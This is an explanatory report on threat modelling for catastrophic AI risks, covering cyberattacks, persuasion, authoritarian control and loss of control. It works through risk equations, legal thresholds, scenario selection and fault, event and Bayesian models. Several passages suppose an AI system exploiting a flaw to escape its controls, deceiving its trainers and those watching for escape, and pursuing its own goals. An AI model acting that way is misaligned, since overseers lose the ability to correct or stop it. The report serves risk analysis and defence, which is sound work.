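# Threat modelling of catastrophic AI risks: cyberattacks, mass persuasion, authoritarian control and loss of control

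## What a threat model is and what counts as a catastrophe

A threat model is a structured account of how a particular harm could happen. It describes where the danger comes from, who or what starts the chain of events, which steps follow, what the target is and how much damage results. Reactor engineers and computer-security specialists have written such accounts for decades. Researchers, AI companies and regulators now do the same for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write text and software and carry out tasks across many fields. Some of the harms they fear have never happened, so nobody can estimate them by counting past cases.

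A burglary illustrates the parts of a threat model. The burglar's crowbar is a hazard, a possible source of harm that does no damage until someone uses it. The burglar is the threat actor, meaning whoever or whatever drives the steps towards harm. In work on AI, the threat actor may be a person, a group, a state or an AI system. The burglar picks a house, forces the back door, takes the jewellery and leaves before anyone calls the police. This sequence of events is the pathway, and the loss of the jewellery is the harm. A scenario is a pathway with the details specified, such as the kind of burglar, the kind of house and the way in.

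### The risk equation

Risk combines three quantities:

risk = how often the chain starts × the probability that it completes × the damage when it does

Suppose, as an invented example, that burglars in a town make 200 attempts a year. Half of them get in, four in five of those who get in find something worth taking, and three in four of those get away with it. The probability of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.3. If the average loss is $2,000, burglary costs the town 200 × 0.3 × $2,000, or $120,000 a year. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so they can be multiplied.

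That $120,000 is the baseline, the level of risk before anything changes. Now a shop starts selling a cheap tool that opens nine locks in ten. The chance of getting in rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The AI literature calls such an increase over the baseline "uplift" when access to an AI system causes it. The yearly loss rises to $216,000. If the tool also attracts people who would never have used a crowbar, and attempts double, the loss reaches $432,000.

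Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply the same arithmetic to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written for the research organisation SaferAI. They split the frequency term in two, which gives their models four factors: the number of threat actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage from each successful attack.

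The product of likelihood and consequences can mislead on its own. A thousand incidents a year at $1 million each and a 1% yearly chance of a single $100 billion loss both average $1 billion a year, but a society can absorb the small incidents and might not recover from the large one. For catastrophes, it is safer to keep the elements separate, as Kaplan and Garrick did in 1981 when they defined risk as a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition as its starting point.

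### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American security agencies often divide risk differently, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026), a report on AI and global security, adopts their scheme: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat means the actors and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat through, whether in software, in institutions or in the way people work with machines. Consequence means the resulting harm and how far it spreads. In the burglary, these are the burglar with his crowbar, the weak back door and the lost jewellery. These terms do not match the three terms of the chain one to one, because a more capable threat can mean both more attempts and a better chance that each succeeds.

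A threat model's main use is to show where someone could intervene. Polio vaccination greatly lowered the risk by making populations less vulnerable and reducing the effective threat, even though the virus survived. Cold War hotlines made the nuclear powers less vulnerable to misreading each other, while arms treaties limited the consequences by capping arsenals. The report's example of uncontrolled consequences is the malware NotPetya, which spread automatically between connected systems and disrupted organisations far beyond its original target.

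The Federation of American Scientists warns against reading the scheme as a literal equation, because its factors are not fixed. Attackers adapt to defences; a burglar who meets a new lock, for example, tries the next house. AI makes the scheme harder still to apply because it can increase what attackers are able to do, add weak points by making systems more complex and opaque, and shorten the time for a response, all at the same time. When an AI system escapes oversight, threat and vulnerability also become harder to separate, because a weakness in supervision is what turns the system into a threat.

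### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Much of the writing on AI risk tries to correct the mistake of treating a test of what a tool can do as a measure of the harm it would cause. A laboratory could test the lock-opening tool on a hundred locks and report that it opens ninety. That result would establish one number in the chain, but not how many people would buy the tool, which houses they would choose, or whether the police would arrive sooner.

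A high score on a set of hacking problems is likewise evidence about a hazard, so Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output. Relying on scores can overstate the risk when a system has an alarming ability that no likely attacker wants or that existing defences limit. It can also understate the risk, because two abilities that each look tolerable alone may together complete a chain of steps that leads to harm. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for modelling whole pathways. Capability is also only one kind of hazard. A system can be dangerous because it tends to deceive its users, or because of the tools and access that people give it.

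AI developers' safety frameworks rest mostly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company says it will add safeguards. A risk threshold, by contrast, is a level of likelihood and severity of harm that must not be exceeded. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Nobody can yet hold an AI system to a standard like that. Developers can measure an ability before release, but data on harm that AI has caused remain scarce, as the same researchers acknowledge. Capability thresholds are therefore a reasonable stopgap, but staying below one does not show that the risk is low.

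### Where the practice comes from

The practice comes from reactor safety and computer security. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, diagrams that break an accident into smaller events. The study's analysts gave each small event a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole accident. The aerospace and chemical industries refined the method. Computer security had to account for attackers, who deliberately look for the weakest point, as a failing pump does not. Methods such as STRIDE and PASTA give analysts a vocabulary for breaking an attacker's behaviour into steps. FAIR, another security framework, divides risk into the frequency of threat events, vulnerability and the size of the loss, which is close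 to the equation above.

The inherited reactor and security methods do not fit AI exactly. The reactor methods assume that analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for general-purpose systems in open-ended environments. The security methods assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly.

These two origins also explain why the terminology is loose. Touzet and colleagues use "risk modelling" for the whole activity and "threat modelling" for the part where an adversary usually intends the harm. Other writers use the two terms interchangeably. The broad use of "threat model" is convenient for AI because one of the main worries is harm that no human intends.

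### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude, and a ranking of risks can change with the definition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, sets the line at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, must materially contribute to it in one of three ways:

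- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Legislators chose the number of victims required and changed it during drafting. It was more than 100 people in one California State Assembly committee analysis and more than 50 in an Assembly analysis of a later version of the bill.

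The conditions exclude more cases than the numerical thresholds do. On a plain reading, the clause on cyberattacks does not cover a criminal who closely directs a model through an attack, because a human is supervising. A persuasion campaign that undermines an election over months is hard to call a single incident, and it may not damage any property. The Act also exempts the federal government's lawful activity, so it does not cover some forms of authoritarian control.

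*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets a far higher threshold. On its five-level severity scale, a catastrophe means, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. An accident that kills 60 people meets the Californian threshold but is only "substantial" on the survey's scale, the level for 1 to 99 casualties. A cyberattack that costs $5 billion also meets California's financial threshold but is "severe" on the survey's scale.

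The two definitions also set different ratios of financial loss to casualties. The survey's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times California's, but its threshold for money is only 100 times as high. The Act's thresholds work out to $20 million per casualty, and the survey's to $100,000 per death. Nobody proposed these ratios as prices for a life, but they affect what a ranking means. On the survey's scale, a risk that mostly destroys money can look as catastrophic as one that kills on a vast scale, because the top category's financial threshold is low relative to its death threshold.

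Saeri and colleagues suggest that a lasting authoritarian regime might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million on their scale, and acknowledge that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm when they rated the same risk. The scale does at least include political harm, which a count of deaths and property damage leaves out.

### Who now requires threat models

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out steps for doing so. Companies that sign the Code commit to developing scenarios for each risk they identify (Measure 2.2), modelling the risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods that build on those scenarios (Measure 3.3), and estimating its probability and severity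 (Measure 3.4). Signing is optional, and providers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement.

The central phrase in Measure 3.3 is "state of the art", which the Code's glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" without naming a method. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among specialists that could settle which methods qualify. Measure 3.4 accepts a verbal score such as "moderate" as an estimate, so companies need not give numbers. They must consider their risk modelling when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but the tiers they use to judge it may be based on capabilities alone. A company could therefore comply fully with the Code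 without publishing anything that outsiders could check against later events.

SB 53 requires less, since developers do not have to trace a pathway from capability to harm. Frontier developers with yearly revenues above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from their internal use of models. The voluntary commitments that 16 developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul also let them choose how to assess risks.

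### Four pathways

In AI-assisted cyberattacks, criminals or states use AI to find weaknesses in software, write the code that exploits them and run more attacks than their staff could manage. Catastrophe here usually means the failure of critical infrastructure or very large financial losses.

Mass persuasion is the use of AI to shift the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of a few powerful decision-makers, through argument, deception or messages tailored to each person. The Code calls this harmful manipulation and lists it among the risks every signatory must assess.

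Authoritarian control covers governments that use AI to entrench themselves and small groups that use it to seize power. In both cases, AI systems do work that once needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and police. The Code mentions concentration of power only as an example for companies to consider, but the experts Saeri and colleagues consulted placed it among the five most severe risks.

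Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The system itself is then the threat actor, and analysts have to work out what it might do and why without the records of past behaviour they have for criminals and armed forces.

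## Choosing which scenarios to model

An AI system that can write software, hold conversations and operate other programs could contribute to more kinds of harm than anyone could list. Each harm could come about in many ways, with different people causing and suffering it. Analysts have time to study only a few scenarios in detail. They won't estimate the risk from the scenarios they leave out, so their estimate of the total risk may be low only because they omitted the worst case.

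The aim is to model a few scenarios that represent many others. Murray and colleagues argue that the scenarios used to decide whether to release a system need to represent a sufficiently large part of the possible harm. For instance, a model of ransomware at a hospital can also inform judgements about a chain of dental clinics if the attackers, methods and losses are similar, but it is of little use for a power grid.

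Analysts who model each scenario in more depth can cover fewer of them. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply reactor safety methods to AI and choose breadth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer about a risk that matters less. That seems right for this stage, because analysts can refine rough estimates later, but only for scenarios they have written down.

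### Working forward and backward

An analyst can work forward from something a system can do and ask what could follow. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, advanced reasoning lets someone exploit a security flaw, which disrupts critical infrastructure and so harms society. An analyst can also work backward from an outcome that must not happen and ask what would have to come first. For example, mass manipulation of a society would require detailed modelling of human psychology, which would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.

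Analysts who work forward from AI abilities to possible harms tend to focus on the abilities that developers already test. Working backward from harmful outcomes covers only outcomes that someone has already thought of, but it can reveal routes that need no remarkable ability, such as using a stolen password to start a blackout. Analysts can therefore work backward to check for scenarios missing from a list they built by working forward.

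*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to argue that a system lacks dangerous hacking abilities, proposes a shortcut in which developers start with the easiest scenarios, meaning those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the system cannot help with these, it probably cannot help with harder ones. This reasoning applies only while the system fails at the easiest scenarios. It also assumes that abilities arrive roughly in order of difficulty, but AI systems often do well at some hard tasks and badly at some easier ones.

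### Combining actor, target and method

Murray and colleagues divide the possible harms by who attacks, whom they attack and how. They use existing classifications where they can, so that others can repeat the selection. For cyberattacks, they take the attackers from a scale by the research organisation RAND, which grades hacking operations from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). The targets come from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure, such as healthcare, finance and transport. The methods come from a study that drew on more than 12,000 incidents involving AI. This gives 560 combinations, or 112 pairings of target and method for each level of attacker.

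The researchers then keep combinations that have been common in past attacks and drop unrealistic ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target. From the rest, they choose scenarios in which AI would give attackers a skill they lacked, let them attack more often, or make possible an attack that existing defences would have stopped. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) refined their list over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts and ended with nine scenarios.

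Pruning is the weak point when modelling catastrophes. Past attacks are a guide to what is common, and catastrophes are rare. Judgements of plausibility also rest on what attackers could do before they had AI, and AI may change what they can do. A strict filter might have removed the safety case template's own example of a scenario worth testing, in which a non-expert uses AI to attack critical national infrastructure. Murray and colleagues allow for this by adding some novel scenarios. It would be safer to ask what AI changes before discarding any scenario as unrealistic.

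### Going through a system aspect by aspect

Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system and its surroundings. Their "aspect-oriented hazard analysis" sorts these into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of biology or of software vulnerabilities;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access;
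- impact domains, the parts of human life or nature where harm occurs, such as infrastructure or public health.

Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards and finally individual hazards. Assessors go through the branches one by one and write scenarios for each. The individual hazards in the taxonomy are only examples, and assessors add their own from sources such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques.

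Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest plausible level for that system, hold everything else fixed, and ask which new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this "bottleneck analysis", although in most risk modelling a bottleneck is the step that most limits how often a pathway is completed. Assessors also consider both success and failure, since a system can cause harm by succeeding at a dangerous task or failing at a useful one. Deeper versions of the procedure then combine aspects. For example, logical reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network could together permit attack planning that would be impossible without all three.

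This is the most thorough of the three procedures, but the work grows quickly with the number of aspects. Ten aspects make 45 pairs, and forty make 780. Organisations can choose a shallow version that stops at groups of aspects, but Murray and colleagues still describe the resulting choice of scenarios as "potentially overwhelming". Assessors decide for themselves when they have looked at an aspect for long enough, and they record why.

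The taxonomy also does not stop assessors from favouring familiar scenarios, because they choose which pathways to develop within each aspect partly by consulting prominent threat models. In 2025 the tool was a spreadsheet in initial user testing, and its designers left it to future studies to measure how consistent different assessors' results would be.

### Describing risks along seven dimensions

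*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk by seven properties. The table lists these properties for cyberattacks and for geopolitical risk, by which Chin means a war that grows out of a race to develop AI.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Cyber offence | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate harm or accident | Intentional | Unintentional |
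| Competency | AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both cause the harm | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Single-agent | Variable |
| Linearity | A direct chain or one with feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Harm stays with those involved or spills over to others | Internalised | Externalised |
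| Order | A direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order | Second-order |

Chin profiles six risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, and environmental damage. Three are on the list because AI developers usually test for them, and the other three because they have distinct profiles and more people now consider them credible. The dimensions therefore describe an existing list, but they can still reveal gaps in it. For example, none of the six profiles combines intent with a non-linear path, as a deliberate campaign to wear down trust in elections over many years would.

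Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, and some of the ratings are disputable. The paper rates gradual loss of control as "variable" in competency and order in one place, and as competent and first-order in another. It also treats the harm from cyberattacks as internalised, which does not fit the spread of NotPetya.

### One capability, three results

Suppose that an AI system becomes very good at finding flaws in software.

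Analysts can build scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a method. For example, a criminal group uses the system to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, then locks the patient records and demands a ransom. Analysts can estimate how many such groups exist, how often they attack, how often they succeed and what each attack costs. They would probably miss a breach that happens because a hospital trusted the system to check its software and the system overlooked a flaw. They could also miss an AI system that exploits a flaw to escape its own controls, because RAND's scale grades operations carried out by people.

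Assessors who went through the aspects would probably find both omissions. They would find the breach by asking what happens if the system does its job badly, and the escape by combining skill at finding flaws with access to a network. Wisakanto and colleagues also sketch a case in which developers who are careless but not malicious start a chain of events that ends in automated attacks across critical infrastructure. Assessors still lack a clear reason to put one scenario ahead of another at the end. They estimate likelihood in bands that mostly span a factor of ten, so a scenario could become twice as likely and stay in the same band.

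Under Chin's dimensions, the capability has the cyber-offence profile, which suggests general safeguards such as checking who the customers are. Changing one entry at a time suggests further scenarios. If the harm is unintentional, a security test might accidentally shut down a power company's network. If several agents interact, attacking and defending systems might react to each other faster than staff can follow. But the profile does not specify an attacker, a victim or a sequence of events. Because the entity is "variable", the criminal group and the escaped AI system also share a profile, although they need different safeguards.

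| Procedure | Coverage | Effort | Readiness for estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, target and method (Murray and colleagues) | Good where there is an identifiable attacker; weak on accidents and slow harms | Moderate if good classifications exist | High: each scenario breaks down into quantities and probabilities |
| Aspects of the system (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Broadest, including accidents and combinations | High, unless assessors stay with broad groups | Medium: bands of likelihood and severity |
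| Seven dimensions (Chin) | Broad but coarse | Low | Low: no probabilities or severities |

These strengths are a reason to use the procedures together. Analysts can go through the aspects briefly to find candidate scenarios, then use the dimensions to check which kinds of harm are missing. They can then specify the actor, target and method for the few scenarios they intend to estimate.

### A ready-made list of risks

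Analysts can start from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which collects risks from published classifications. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) count 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sort them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They suggest using the subdomains as a checklist. A checklist is useful because the documents cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and only 7% of the documents include risks from several AI systems interacting.

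*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) described the first version of the repository, which held 777 risks in 23 subdomains. The number of risks has since more than doubled, but the researchers have added only one subdomain, for risks from interacting systems. This is mild evidence that the broad headings cover most of what people have written about, although the researchers fit new entries into existing headings where they can. It is weak evidence about harms that nobody has written about.

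An analyst can also tick off a heading without covering every risk under it. One subdomain combines disinformation, surveillance and censorship, so an analyst who models fake news before an election could tick it without considering mass surveillance by a government. Analysts can use the repository to find risks they have overlooked, but it does not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact, so they need other evidence to decide which ones to model.

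### How selection goes wrong

Vivid scenarios get more attention than dull ones. Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and builds drones. Such a story is easier to remember than a gradual decline in the quality of public information, which has no obvious climax. In the 2024 version of the repository, 54% of the documents discussed cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but only 12% discussed the pollution of the information ecosystem. These counts don't show which danger is greater, but analysts who draw their list of scenarios from the literature will reproduce the imbalance.

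Ease of measurement also influences which scenarios researchers model. Touzet and colleagues observe that what researchers quantify depends more on what they can measure than on which scenarios matter most. Murray and colleagues first applied their method to cyberattacks, partly because the field is well suited to quantification. This makes cyberattacks a sensible test case, but it doesn't show that they deserve the most attention.

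Analysts leave out slow harms that have no starting event because they have nothing to enter as the first term of the risk equation. Chin finds no single event that triggers the environmental harm from data centres, because emissions accumulate continuously. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method applies to diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption.

Sudden disasters can have causes that develop over years. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American shares lost almost $1 trillion in market value and recovered in less than half an hour. Investigators traced the fall to one large sell order and the automated selling that followed. A threat model that started with the order would omit the years in which trading firms had handed decisions to algorithms. Analysts can include slow harms by estimating how likely a society is to reach a particular condition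 by a given date, as Wisakanto and colleagues do for outcomes within a set period.

Scenarios also overlap. Suppose one scenario covers ransomware against hospitals, with expected losses of $300 million a year, and another covers all attacks that use stolen passwords, with expected losses of $500 million. If $200 million of those losses come from attacks that belong to both scenarios, the true total is $600 million, not $800 million. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap so that they miss fewer hazards, and they report the highest risk level they find instead of a sum. Overlap is useful while analysts search for scenarios, but they have to remove it before adding up the results.

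### A test of coverage

A reviewer can test a finished list by asking whether anyone can name a plausible catastrophe that no listed scenario covers. A scenario covers a catastrophe only if the scenario's estimates would also apply to that catastrophe. This requires a similar actor, the same decisive steps and comparable damage, not just a shared heading such as "cyber risk".

Chin's six risks fail this test, though the paper does not present them as exhaustive. A small group of officials could use AI to seize a government, but none of the six pathways describes this. Chin discusses the 1973 Chilean coup, but as an analogy for a takeover by an AI system. The paper also mentions surveillance by authoritarian regimes but does not model it.

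When a reviewer finds such a gap, the analysts can add a scenario, widen an existing one or record why they left the case out. Finding no gap is only weak evidence that none exists, because reviewers have often read the same papers as the analysts. People from other fields are more likely to name something new, but they will miss some dangers too. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample margin for missed dangers in the final assessment.

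## Drawing the causal chain

When analysts choose a scenario, it is often little more than a sentence, such as "criminals lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom". Two readers can accept that sentence while one assumes that the hospital had no backups and the other that the criminals destroyed them. To draw the scenario, an analyst has to decide which events must happen, which are alternatives and what order they come in. A critic can then object to a particular arrow or point out a missing box. A drawing also helps people choose safeguards. Chin, for example, uses drawn pathways to find measures that fit a specific step.

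### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm, which engineers call the top event, and works backward to its causes. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 to assess a missile launch control system, and Boeing began using it for civil aircraft in 1966, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). Starting from failure is practical because, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) points out, people who might disagree over whether an aircraft design is a success will hardly dispute that a crash is a failure.

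The analyst joins events with gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to cause the event above, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. At each level, the analyst looks only for the immediate causes of the event above. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends this because an analyst who goes straight to more distant causes can miss one in between.

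Suppose that the top event is a hospital losing its patient records. Three events matter, with these invented probabilities for one year:

- A: attackers get in with a stolen password and lock the records (0.1);
- B: attackers get in through a software flaw and lock the records (0.2);
- C: the hospital cannot restore the records from its backups (0.3).

The harm needs C and either A or B. Assume for now that the events are independent, so that knowing about one tells the analyst nothing about the others. The chance that neither A nor B happens is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which leaves a 0.28 chance that at least one does. The AND gate multiplies this by the chance that the backups fail:

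0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084

The hospital therefore has an 8.4% chance of losing its records in a year.

The tree also yields the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. Here they are {A, C} and {B, C}, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.06. These add up to 0.09 instead of 0.084 because the sum counts twice the case in which all three events happen. Analysts usually accept this small error. Cut sets are useful even without numbers. A set with only one event would mean that a single failure could cause the harm. In this tree, C appears in both sets, so better backups would help against either kind of break-in.

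Backups may still not be the best investment. Halving C would reduce the risk to 0.28 × 0.15, or 0.042, while removing B entirely would reduce it to 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. Removing B is better, but only if the hospital can do it. Halving B would reduce the risk only to 0.057, so halving C would be better than that.

Fault trees suit cyberattacks, where a break-in either succeeds or fails. They can also represent a coup, which might require both that security forces obey the plotters and that courts or officials fail to stop them. Fault trees suit mass persuasion poorly, because persuasion comes in degrees. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree whose top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, with branches for convincing fake media, failed human oversight and amplification by recommendation algorithms. An analyst would struggle to say when an election counts as destabilised,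 or how much amplification is enough. Fault trees also represent time badly, as the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* acknowledges.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) analyses loss of control using a fault tree that ends in a catastrophe caused by an AI far more capable than people. It combines the tree with an influence diagram, which adds the decisions people could make along the way. The tree organises the argument, but the paper does not estimate any probabilities.

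### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs forward from a first event, branching on whether each safeguard works or fails. Suppose an intruder has entered the hospital's network. There is a 0.6 probability that staff notice within an hour, in which case the disruption is minor. If they don't, there is a 0.7 probability that the backups work and the hospital loses a few days. If the backups fail too, it loses weeks.

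| Staff notice within an hour? | Backups work? | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Does not matter | Minor disruption | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | Days of disruption | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| No | No | Weeks of disruption | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |

Each probability is again conditional on the earlier steps, so the 0.7 must be the chance that backups survive an undetected intruder. That chance may be much lower than their chance of surviving an ordinary fault.

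An analyst can assign a different amount of damage to each ending of an event tree, whereas a fault tree covers only one harm. Engineers often combine the two, using a fault tree to estimate the probability that a particular safeguard fails. Each extra yes-or-no question in an event tree can double the number of endings, so ten questions can produce 1,024. According to NASA, a full assessment of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

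Event trees suit cyberattacks and attempted coups, which have a recognisable beginning followed by a series of responses. They are less useful for a slow loss of trust in public information, since the analyst would have to invent a first event.

A bow-tie joins a fault tree to an event tree. The analyst puts a critical event in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then marks the barriers on both sides. In Touzet and colleagues' example, the critical event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. On the left, a system might deceive the people training it, and the barriers include adversarial testing and limits on computing power. On the right, the agent acquires resources and pursues its own goals, and the barriers include an internationally coordinated shutdown.

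A bow-tie diagram shows clearly when nearly all the safeguards are on one side. It can also make the safeguards look more independent than they are. An AI system that can deceive its testers might also deceive the people who are supposed to notice that it has escaped. The format suits cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control, but if people hand over control gradually, there is no single event to put in the centre.

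Researchers had already applied most of these diagrams to AI before the recent work on quantifying its risks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, lists fault trees, event trees and influence diagrams of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, and a bow-tie diagram of the controls on releasing a harmful system.

### Attack chains

An attack chain lists, in order, the steps an attacker has to complete. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, a widely used version, runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final action against the target. The steps are joined by a single AND gate, so the attack succeeds only if every step does. Researchers can test an AI system on the skill each step requires, and defenders can intervene at each step, which makes the attack chain the natural format for modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks.

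The analyst has to decide how finely to divide the chain. Murray and colleagues split steps until an expert can estimate each one and the different ways AI might help fall into separate steps. They leave out steps that would help the attacker but are not necessary. They also leave out steps that can fail only for a reason already counted, because counting the same obstacle twice would make the attack look too difficult.

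More detail does not always improve the estimate. If an expert is asked whether a state's hackers will get into a network, she can draw on everything she knows about break-ins. If the analyst splits the question into particular methods, the list will miss some. NASA similarly advises against including every part of a machine in a fault tree. A valve can have more than a hundred parts, and showing them all would make the valve itself hard to recognise.

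A plain chain can't represent alternatives, so Murray and colleagues add OR gates where attackers can try several methods, and a "CHOICE" gate where using one method rules out the others. For example, a thief who smuggles data out through an insider may not dare to send it over the network as well. In the hospital tree, if attackers can try only one way in and choose each half the time, their chance of getting in falls from 0.28 to 0.15, and the risk to the records falls from 0.084 to 0.045.

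Attack graphs go further and map the routes an intruder can take between machines, but they become unwieldy for large networks. Outside cybersecurity, analysts have no agreed list of steps. Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue for harmful manipulation or loss of control, so two analysts could divide the same scenario into steps that are hard to compare.

### When one step affects the next

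Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers pass each one half the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Suppose that attackers differ in skill. Half of them pass the first step, and each attacker who passes it has a 0.8 probability of passing each of the four later steps. The probability of passing all five steps is then 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%, which is more than six times the figure from the calculation that treated the steps as independent.

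Testing each step separately would not reveal the error. If the attackers who fail the first step would pass each later step only 20% of the time, the average pass rate for every step is still 50%. The analyst needs to know how the same attackers perform on several steps.

The problem is likely to be common with AI because its abilities tend to improve together. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. They find that most current risk models still assume independence, with little justification. One reason is that estimating how each pair of quantities is related takes work. Reactor and aerospace engineers face the same difficulty with common causes, such as a manufacturing defect that makes several identical valves fail at once. NASA warns that engineers who leave out common causes can seriously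 underestimate the chance of an accident.

Dependence can also lower the risk, as it can under an OR gate. If every attacker who could use a stolen password could also exploit the software flaw, the password would add nothing, and the chance of a break-in would be 0.2, instead of the 0.28 it would be if the two were independent. Passing one step can also make the next harder, for instance if the attacker moves so fast that an alarm goes off. Because dependence can raise or lower the risk, an analyst can't correct for it by simply adding a margin to the final figure. In the debate over loss of control, a particular point of dispute is whether long chains of multiplied estimates systematically understate the danger.

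### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents dependence directly. Each node is an event or condition, and an arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probability of the second. When several steps share a cause, the analyst can add that cause as a node with an arrow to each step.

For the five-step attack, the extra node could be skill. Suppose that half of all groups are skilled and pass each step with probability 0.8, while the others pass each step with probability 0.2. The average for each step is again 0.5. The chance of completing the attack is:

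0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.164

This is a little lower than 20% because even a skilled group may now fail the first step.

Analysts can also use the network to revise their estimates as evidence arrives. Before the attack, a group has a 50% chance of being skilled. That rises to 80% if it passes the first step, and to 94% if it also passes the second. They could use an AI system's test results in the same way, updating the estimates for every step that depends on the ability tested.

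Murray and colleagues combine their estimates using Bayesian networks that contain pieces of fault and event trees. The networks still leave out some connections to keep the calculation manageable. For instance, they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. When an analyst suspects that two quantities are connected but cannot identify the cause, a mathematical function called a copula can make them vary together.

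These networks suit mass persuasion better than trees do, because they can represent a factor that makes an outcome more likely without being necessary for it. For example, a voter's prior beliefs, trust in the source and exposure to a message could all affect whether she changes her mind. The networks also suit any pathway in which one AI capability affects several steps. Jackson and colleagues have proposed using them to set risk thresholds.

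The probability tables in a causal network are hard to fill in. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these numbers for situations that nobody has seen. The arrows are also assumptions, and if an important one is missing, a precise calculation will not correct the error.

### Finding the bottleneck

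To find a pathway's bottleneck, the analyst sets each step's probability to 1 in turn, keeps the others unchanged and recalculates the pathway's overall probability. The step that produces the largest increase is the bottleneck.

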